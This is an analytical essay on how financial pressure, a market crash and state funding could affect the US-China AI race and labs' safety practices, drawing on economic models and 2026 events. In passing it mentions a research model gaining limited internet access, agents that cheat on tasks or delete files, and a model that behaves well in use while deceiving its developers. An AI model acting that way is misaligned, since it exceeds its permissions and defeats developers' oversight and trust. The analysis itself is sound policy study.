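In a war of attrition, the company leaves because it no longer expects to win. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) explained in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* how a richer rival can also drive out a company whose business is sound. Investors often threaten to stop funding a company after poor results, to discourage managers from wasting or hiding money. But the threat gives a rival a reason to cause poor results, for example by selling below cost. An earlier version, *Agency problems, financial contracting, and predation* (1988), assumes that everyone knows the company is worth funding. The rival still succeeds, by damaging the company's relationship with its creditors.

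In an invented example, a company needs an investment of 1 in each of two years and earns either 8 or 0 each year, with equal probability. Only the managers know how much it earned, and they keep whatever they hide. They will pay investors nothing in the second year, so that year is worth 4 to them on average. If investors refuse to fund the second year after managers report earning 0, managers who earned 8 in the first year will pay up to 4 to stay in business. At a payment of 4, investors expect a profit of 0.5 × (4 − 1) − 1 = 0.5.

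Now suppose a rival can spend 1 to cut the company's chance of a good first year from 50% to 25%. The company is then 25 percentage points more likely to lose its funding. If having the market to itself in the second year is worth an extra 5 to the rival, the attack's expected gain is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, more than it cost. Investors who foresee the attack expect to lose money, so they will not lend.

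The investors can protect the company by being more lenient. If they promise to refinance after one in five bad reports, the rival's gain falls to 1 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But managers then risk less by lying and will hand over only 3.2 after a good year, so the investors only break even. Bolton and Scharfstein concluded that the best contract balances protection from rivals against discipline for managers, so a fairly soft budget constraint can be a sensible defense.

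A company could also protect itself by raising plenty of cash in advance, which would make an attack pointless. The largest American technology companies already hold hundreds of billions of dollars and could sustain high spending for 12 to 24 months without much harm to their credit, according to Caixin's summary of a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's. AI laboratories that must raise new capital regularly are much more exposed.

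Chinese developers already put pressure on American prices. In *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that Anthropic charged $25 for the same amount of output that cost about 28 cents from DeepSeek. Low Chinese prices could make an American laboratory's financial results look poor to its investors even if nobody intended to drive it out of the market.

The Chinese laboratories, however, do not fit the deep-pocket model very well, because they need investors too. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that models anyone can download for free bring in little direct revenue, and that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The deep-pocket model may better describe competition inside the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic face Alphabet.

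### Where AI departs from the models

In a war of attrition, competitors fight for a single prize, cannot return after they quit, and earn nothing while they compete. Many American strategists think AI has a single prize because, as Allison describes, they believe the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive and irreversible advantage. If they are wrong, AI is a collection of markets in which the second-place competitor can still earn good money. Goujon and colleagues note that customers can switch between models far more easily than they can replace hardware, and that many companies use several models at once.

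Leaving AI need not be permanent either. Britain returned to AI research within about a decade, and METI returned to chips after letting Elpida fail. But returning takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an ordinary large data center takes one to two years to build and a new advanced chip factory four to five. One company's exit also would not take America out of the race. If OpenAI ran out of money, a richer American company could hire its staff and take over its computers.

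Income earned during the race probably matters most. If customers cover 80% of the company's annual cost in the example, staying costs it only 0.2 a year, and a 2% chance that the state will quit is enough to justify staying. The leading American developers already have substantial revenue, so even a rival that would never quit might not drive them out.

### How deep a cut would close the gap

*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025. If Chinese spending stayed flat, American companies would still spend four times as much after a 60% cut, and parity would require a 90% cut. In general, if one side spends r times as much as the other and the other's spending stays constant, it loses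 its lead only after cutting its spending by a fraction 1 − 1/r.

The ratio of American to Chinese spending depends on what one counts. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) gives figures from CICC, a Chinese investment firm, for big technology companies and for venture capital. Moody's expected the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, and leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion. Moody's called this roughly six to one, but its figures are closer to five to one.

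| Measure | American spending as a multiple of Chinese | After a 60% American cut | Cut needed for parity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data-center investment, 2025 | 10 | 4 | 90% |
| Big technology companies, 2025 | 6 | 2.4 | 83% |
| Big technology companies, 2026 | about 5 | about 2 | about 80% |
| AI venture capital, 2025 | 29 | 12 | 97% |

Chinese spending would probably keep growing. Suppose it grew 39% a year, the rate Rhodium expects for 2027, while American spending stayed 60% below its old level. China would catch up in a little over four years if the US had originally spent ten times as much, or in a little over two years if it had spent five times as much. The US would therefore still spend more after a brief crash, but might not after a slump of several years. A funder able to ignore low returns would have its main advantage in a long slump.

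A dollar also buys more construction in China, where land and building are cheaper. Caixin, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that data-center capacity at the end of 2025 was 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, a ratio of less than two to one. The agency expects 100 gigawatts in the United States and 67 in China by 2030. These figures measure electricity for all data centers, so they understate the American lead in AI, which depends on how much calculation the chips can do per watt.

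### Chips already built, and who may buy them

A cut in spending slows the purchase of new chips but leaves the old ones running. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15%. From that starting point, if American companies bought no more chips and China's capacity grew by 50% a year, China would need about four years to catch up. It could take less time because chips become outdated and eventually fail.

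The leading laboratories could also expand during a slump by taking a larger share of existing computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their computing faster than the industry as a whole. If other data center tenants went bankrupt, these laboratories could rent the vacant facilities cheaply, provided they still had money.

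Even with patient funding, Chinese companies would find it harder to pick up such bargains because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips. Some rent advanced chips abroad and some have obtained smuggled ones, but Goujon and colleagues warn that tighter American rules could close both routes.

A crash might weaken export controls on chips. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) predicts that a glut of chips would make manufacturers push harder for permission to sell to China, and that a government facing a recession would be more willing to make a deal. An August 2026 opinion article in The Week suggests instead that a crash could leave fewer, more cautious chip suppliers and reduce China's access. Looser controls seem more plausible for the first year or two, when suppliers would have unsold stock. They may also be the most likely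 way for an American crash to help China, since Chinese companies have lacked chips more than money.

### What a follower gets from the leader

Chinese developers also depend on American models, in part through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's research without most of the cost. Goujon and colleagues say that without better information about who uses American models and computers, it will remain difficult to tell how much of China's progress depends on this.

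BOFIT reports an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. If American progress slowed to half its former speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in 14 months. But if part of their speed came from using the outputs of American models, they would also slow down and take longer. Once they caught up, they would have nobody to copy and would have to find the next improvements with far less computing power.

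The shortage of computing power already limits what Chinese developers can try. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each step of its output, while Chinese developers were still working with tens of billions. He said the shortage also explained China's disadvantages in talent and applications. Researchers learn by running experiments, and the best ones prefer laboratories where they can run many.

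Chinese developers also make discoveries. Moonshot published a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra computation, and American companies can use it too. Imitation therefore helps each side catch up where it is behind, though the follower probably gains more from it at present.

### Who would gain from a crash?

Several analysts have predicted that an American crash would favor China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that American companies would cut back, raise prices and seek military customers, and that poorer countries would turn to cheaper Chinese models. It based this partly on the claim that language models had stopped improving. They have since improved rapidly, but disappointing returns could still cause a crash. The forecast that China would be better insulated looks doubtful,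 because Chinese technology shares fell much more than American ones in the 2026 market declines.

Cytera argues that China could support favored projects through a long downturn, steer government purchases to domestic suppliers, and keep gaining industrial experience while competitors paused. But he expects China to waste more capital in the process, and he does not think an American crash would automatically make it the winner.

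Allison is more worried about what the United States would lose. AI companies made up more than 40% of the American stock market's value before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and data centers accounted for half of all business investment. He warns that a failed bet on AI could cause a severe economic crisis, disrupt plans for defense spending and damage confidence in American power. This could happen even if China gained nothing in AI itself.

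An analysis in Caixin Global takes the opposite view of China's position and argues that underinvestment is the main danger. It argues that AI benefits the whole economy much more than the companies that develop it, so private investors spend too little. High American share prices partly correct this by making investors willing to fund large losses. China has no comparable boom, and the analysis attributes its low investment partly to weak demand and low profit expectations. It recommends state-backed finance, even though some of the money would be wasted.

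That diagnosis undermines the common view that China's AI spending does not depend on profit. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also found that about 34% of the Chinese industries in its figures received state support for one year and 24.5% for more than a decade. Chinese companies have their own reasons to fear an American crash, since 286 of them had shares on American exchanges. Even a government that never reduced its spending might have chosen to spend little in the first place. Allison notes that a lack of money is clearly not what stops China from building more.

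American defense money could replace some of the private money, but probably not all of it. According to the article in The Week, military AI programs would survive a crash because they depend on budgets and established procurement rather than share prices. But if American companies cut the roughly $800 billion they were spending on AI infrastructure by 60%, the shortfall would be $480 billion, about half of what the United States spent on its military in 2025. The Pentagon's contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025 were worth up to $200 million each.

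Saving one laboratory would be much easier. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or between 5% and 6% of the US military budget. The US government could afford that if it considered the laboratory essential. It would then be paying for a capability without expecting a profit, much as Japan does with Rapidus, and the difference between American and Chinese funding would shrink.

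### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Few forecasters have modeled a crash directly. Most numerical forecasts instead examine slower growth in computing. In a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one contributor argued that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI considerably, but that share prices could crash without causing such a fall.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast assumes that private investors are cautious and prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, seeing what each step earns before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to build, and Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait between investments. On the previous trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. The longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

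A government that did not need to see a return could skip some of these waits. Epoch mentions that an "AI Manhattan Project" could speed up construction. A government's insensitivity to profit might therefore matter even without a crash. So far, however, private investors have been bolder than Epoch expected. It assumed OpenAI's computing would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, but the company's planned spending on computing tripled in 2026.

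Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected computing to what AI can do. They used the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that an AI completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model works as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on the computing used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
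2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. In the long run, efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of computing for experiments.
3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then growth in time horizon = c × growth in computing, where c is a constant.

Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay was seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

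The model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 60% cut. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing and planned to add another 100 in the next year, but adds only 40 after the cut. Its computing grows by 40% instead of doubling, which is about half the growth rate on the logarithmic scale the model uses. The time horizon would then take about 14 months to double instead of seven, and longer in later years if the laboratory kept adding only 40 units a year.

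These delays depend on the assumption that computing, rather than human or AI labor, limits research. The evidence for the model comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose time horizons rose with computing roughly as predicted. If AI researchers could find much better algorithms without more computing, progress could speed up during a financial slump.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for that possibility as well as for slower growth in investment and computing. In most of its simulations, most progress comes from software. Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. About three months later, AI Futures Project reported that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that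 Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Because these forecasts change so quickly, they can't be used to date the effect of a crash very precisely.

A short interruption would probably make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continued. A loss of funding would be more damaging, since Anthropic chose this delay and kept its staff and computers. Still, the estimate supports the view that how long a slump lasted would matter more to a race than how suddenly it began.

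### How rivals reacted to Japan in the 1980s

Beliefs about a rival can matter as much as what the rival can do. Japan's MITI presented the Fifth Generation plan to foreign computer scientists at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, before the project had begun. Within three years, the United States, Britain and the European Community had started large computing programs, partly in response.

American companies moved first, in 1982, when William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, led the creation of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that pooled its members' money for long-term research. Its first director was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. Joint research by competitors risked breaking antitrust law, and fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to reduce that risk in 1984.

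The same fear helped DARPA win money for Strategic Computing. In their widely read 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and called for a national response. Feigenbaum knew the field well but had an interest in the outcome, since he had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. British computer companies also used Japan's plans to argue for Alvey.

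The European Community approved ESPRIT, its own program of joint research by companies and universities, in February 1984. Its first phase was to cost about 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, split equally between the Community and the participants. The program was partly a response to Japan, but European companies had also been losing ground to IBM for years.

Over their full terms, Strategic Computing, Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT together cost well over $2 billion, at least five times as much as the Fifth Generation, the program that had caused the alarm. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the reaction, because the three programs covered a wider range of technology.

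Foreign observers were right that Japanese companies were becoming formidable, especially in memory chips, but they wrongly treated an ambitious research plan as evidence that Japan would soon lead in AI. MITI's persistence did not give Japan that lead.

Although a rival's commitment persuades the other side to leave in the war of attrition, Japan's commitment persuaded others to enter. It made the prize look more valuable and gave people who already wanted research money an argument that governments would accept. Something similar could happen again. Allison found no evidence that China is secretly running a state-led Manhattan Project for AI. But if Beijing announced one during an American crash, officials in Washington would have a strong argument for replacing lost private money, even if the Chinese project was unlikely to work.

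## Safety norms when one side need not earn a profit

Governments can enter a race because they fear a rival, and competitors can take fewer precautions for the same reason. AI developers follow some safety norms, which are shared expectations about testing, disclosure or restraint that nobody enforces case by case. One example is testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. People disagree about whether developers would be more likely to keep following these norms if one competitor didn't need to earn a profit.

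One view is that laboratories rush because they seek profit. A laboratory that must raise money every year or two has to show investors that it is keeping up, and each month of extra testing makes this harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf criticized much of that essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) but agreed on this point. On this view, a laboratory with guaranteed funding could take more time for testing.

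The opposite view is that the need to earn a profit also discourages carelessness, because victims can sue a company, insurers can raise its premiums, customers can leave and lenders can refuse to lend. Cruise's accident in San Francisco, for example, probably hastened GM's decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. A state laboratory might have no insurer, lender or paying customer, and its government could block lawsuits.

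### A race model without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of safety in an AI race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

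A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses the safety level s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

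Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions equals the full range of capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
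| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know who is ahead. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while one that knows nothing must weigh the danger against an average chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor building trust and merging teams, but warn that sharing information about progress can increase the risk.

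The model does not include money or bankruptcy, but guaranteed funding would matter partly by changing how bad it is to lose. If losing would ruin both of two competing companies, e = 1 for each and the risk is 50%. Suppose a state laboratory that would keep its budget if it lost replaces one of them, with an e of 0.5. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the same equations give a safety level of about 0.78 for the laboratory and 0.68 for the company, and the risk falls to 28%. The company also becomes more careful because its rival has less reason to rush.

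But a government may be the side that can't bear to lose. In this example, two fairly relaxed companies, each with an e of 0.5, would take full precautions. If a government with an e of 1 replaced one of them, the risk would rise from zero to the same 28%. The risk in the model therefore depends on how much the state thinks it would lose if a rival won. Not having to earn a profit could make a laboratory calmer, but a government that considers AI essential to its security could cancel this effect.

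Guaranteed funding also keeps teams in the race. With e = 1, the risk is 67% with three teams and would drop to 50% if one of them ran out of money. A state that rescues the third team keeps the risk at 67%.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. That may be true of a catastrophe that kills millions of people, but smaller accidents mainly hurt outsiders. A team that never has to compensate them has less reason to be careful than the model implies.

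### What tight money does to safety

AI is too new for good statistics on how funding affects safety, but economists have studied the question in older industries. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly if they were small. This is a correlation, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

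Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to isolating the effect of money by studying unexpected changes in companies' cash flow. Injury rates rose after a loss of cash and fell after a windfall. They also rose with debt. Companies short of cash apparently neglected safety even though this was expensive for shareholders too, since companies with more injuries were worth substantially less.

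Lenders do not seem to prevent companies from neglecting safety. Loan contracts often include covenants, such as a minimum level of earnings, and when a company breaks one, the lender gains power over its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* found that when lenders gain this power, pressure to cut costs rises and ordinary employees become less safe at work. This weakens the case for expecting lenders to enforce safety norms in AI, although a lender might pay more attention to an accident large enough to bankrupt the borrower.

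Pressure from the stock market can have a similar effect. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers who needed a little more profit had probably pushed workers harder or cut safety spending.

Plenty of money does not guarantee safety either. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, which sell ore at prices set by world markets that no single mine can influence. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. If the price of ore doubles, an hour spent on safety instead of digging costs twice as much in lost sales. But when mines got more cash without their ore becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

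The mining study is probably the most useful of these for AI. A laboratory in a boom has more money for safety research, but each week of delay also costs it more revenue. Guaranteed state funding resembles the extra cash, which made mines safer, as long as the state doesn't also demand quick results. A government that believes it is in a race would bring back the pressure to move quickly.

Competition need not make an industry dangerous if someone else enforces safety. The American government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. The Cato Institute, which favors deregulation, published figures showing an average of 3.8 fatal accidents a year afterward, compared with 6.3 before. These figures are evidence against the fear that competition would be disastrous, but they don't show that it made flying safer, because better aircraft explain some of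 the improvement.

All these comparisons are imperfect because airlines and mines have accidents often enough for managers to learn what prevents them and for inspectors to know what to look for. The most serious AI accidents have not happened yet, and a laboratory that cuts its testing may see no consequences for years. Because the benefits of AI precautions are so hard to see, tight budgets would probably weaken them at least as much as they weaken precautions in airlines and mines.

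### Public and private owners

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared government-owned and privately owned facilities in the United States that had to follow the same environmental laws. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities.

Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than privately owned ones to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities committed 14% more violations of health standards for drinking water. Regulators were also 20% less likely to fine the public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules. Konisky and Teodoro argue that fines have less effect on a public body because it has no profits to lose and can pass the cost to taxpayers. It can also ask politicians for relief, and a regulator may hesitate to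 punish another part of government.

The same reasoning should apply to a state AI laboratory, perhaps more strongly, because a secret national program might not answer to an independent regulator or to the people it affects, as a town's water utility does. But the study compares local services, where public owners may have had less money for equipment, rather than rich national programs with a government's full attention.

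Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied a change in the opposite direction. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold nearly half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Most of the sellers were private, but state regulators had set their prices to cover their costs, so they had less to gain from running a reactor well. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same years. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity.

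A likely reason is that safety problems shut reactors down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices bore much less of this loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close an unsafe reactor regardless of who owned it.

Profit will likewise improve AI safety when a fault makes the product less useful. Customers dislike an agent that cheats on their tasks or deletes their files, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Developers have less reason to prevent dangers that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well in use but has learned to deceive its developers. No regulator comparable to the nuclear commission can yet close an AI laboratory.

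### Objections to military AI in the 1980s

In 1981, during the Cold War, computer scientists in California began organizing what became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group worried about the use of computers in nuclear war. DARPA, a U.S. government agency, gave them a clear target for criticism in 1983 when it announced its billion-dollar Strategic Computing program. The program's plan suggested that defense against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react in time.

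Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman replied for the group in *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*. They argued that AI would be least reliable in situations its designers had not foreseen, that war consists largely of such situations, and that putting machine judgment into weapons could therefore create a false sense of security. The land vehicle later had trouble with shadows and new asphalt, which gave this argument some support.

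The objections did not stop the program, and DARPA later made cuts for other reasons. Researchers who objected could refuse the money, but DARPA paid for most American AI research, so refusing could mean leaving the field.

David Parnas, a software engineer, had more effect on a related program, missile defense. In 1985 he resigned from an advisory panel that paid its members $1,000 a day, and explained publicly that nobody could trust the program's software because engineers could never test it under realistic conditions and it would have to work the first time. His essays made software reliability a major part of the public debate about missile defense. They did not end the program either, but they gave members of Congress technical reasons to question it.

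Commercial competition gave Google a reason to respond to its employees' objections. In 2018 thousands of them objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google needed to keep its engineers and decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

### A treaty without inspections

The Soviet biological weapons program is a far more serious case. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing or producing these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, responsible for keeping its official copies. Within about two years, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons on a large scale. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

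In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They moved some of the work to Kazakhstan, but the program grew in the following years. It had no shareholders or insurers, and the victims' families could not sue. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

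The treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet government could break it with little risk of being caught. Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Secrecy also made Soviet officials suspicious of other countries. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of a weapons program.

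This is an extreme example, because a secret weapons program differs greatly from a laboratory that publishes its models. It also does not show that states always ignore norms. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, although it didn't need to earn a profit either. American officials doubted that the weapons were useful and did not want poorer countries to copy them. The two governments disagreed about what the weapons were worth.

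### Cuts to ethics teams in 2022 and 2023

Private companies have also dropped precautions. In the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023, several closed teams that studied the effects of their products. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Twitter cut most of its machine learning ethics team that November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven by the end. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI.

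These cuts only partly fit the studies of tight money. Microsoft earned more than $70 billion that fiscal year and could easily have paid the team's seven members. Platformer reported that an executive had told the team about heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Pressure to move fast seems to explain this closure better than a lack of money, as it did in the mines. The teams also worked mostly on bias and harm to users, so their closure is weak evidence of how companies treat research on catastrophic risks.

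### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading American developers chose to slow down. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values).

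Investors tolerated both decisions. On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after its announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

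The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The delay was short, and rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have mattered more to some buyers. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that a company with that much cash would take more care, so a laboratory running out of money would be a harder test.

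Anthropic also gave up more than six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which suggests that even he thinks a company acting alone can wait only a fraction of the time he considers prudent.

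Amodei believes competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the Google protest also shows that companies can change course to keep their staff.

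Karpf was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive first called for a slowdown. He also objected to letting the industry police itself. A leader has something to gain if everyone slows down together, but that would not explain a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself.

Amodei ruled out a complete pause partly for a reason that did not come from investors: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is high enmity toward one particular team. Critics thought his plan already slowed development too much, as in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

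### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the safety incidents of 2026 mainly by asking companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

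1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The text allows for later laws, and Amodei called the Accord only "a start". On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

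The Accord's design depends on features that companies have and state programs often lack. An independent board committee can embarrass a chief executive in front of shareholders, and a bad audit can frighten customers, but neither threat would mean much to a military laboratory. The Accord also does not restrain the government that sponsored it. If Washington replaced lost private money during a crash, as it might, the resulting programs could fall outside these controls.

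### Safety in Chinese laboratories

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed similar safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behavior. Zhipu had also signed international commitments in Seoul that May.

Their practice seems to fall short of these promises. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 and wrote about it for Asia Society, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Regulators concentrated on keeping politically sensitive content out of AI's answers and paid less attention to biological or chemical misuse. Loss of human control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

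Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more optimistic. He thought President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety were groundbreaking, and saw a growing network of institutions that could test advanced models. One of them, the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory, has built a system for running hundreds of tests on other developers' models. But there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release. It also trains large models itself, so it might have to judge its own competitors.

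Several people in Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power cut back on testing. The claim is consistent with the evidence on tight budgets. But it also serves companies that want better chips, and they might not spend the extra computing power on safety.

Most of these laboratories need private investors and paying customers, so they are a poor test of how safety changes when a developer need not earn a profit. DeepSeek, which is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, comes closest to that position. It intends to keep publishing models for anyone to download, which could spread the benefits of AI, but a developer cannot recall a downloaded model if someone finds a dangerous fault in it.

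### Levers on companies and states

Different means of encouraging safety work on companies that need profit and on state programs.

| Lever | Company that needs profit | State program |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and insurance | Make accidents expensive | Mostly absent |
| Customers and investors | Can take their money elsewhere | Matter mainly for exports |
| Objections from staff | Strong when competitors are hiring | Weak when one funder dominates |
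| Fines from regulators | Reduce earnings | Move public money around |
| Treaties | Work through national law | Work directly, if others can check |
| Limits on chips | Restrict both training and testing | Do the same |
| Fear of accidents | Strong if the public would find out | Strong if leaders could not hide them |
| Fear of losing political control | Indirect, through regulation | Probably strong |

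Safety incentives that work through profit are only as strong as a government allows. In 1957 Congress limited how much American nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because it wanted private companies to build reactors. A government that wanted to win an AI race could limit its laboratories' liability in the same way.

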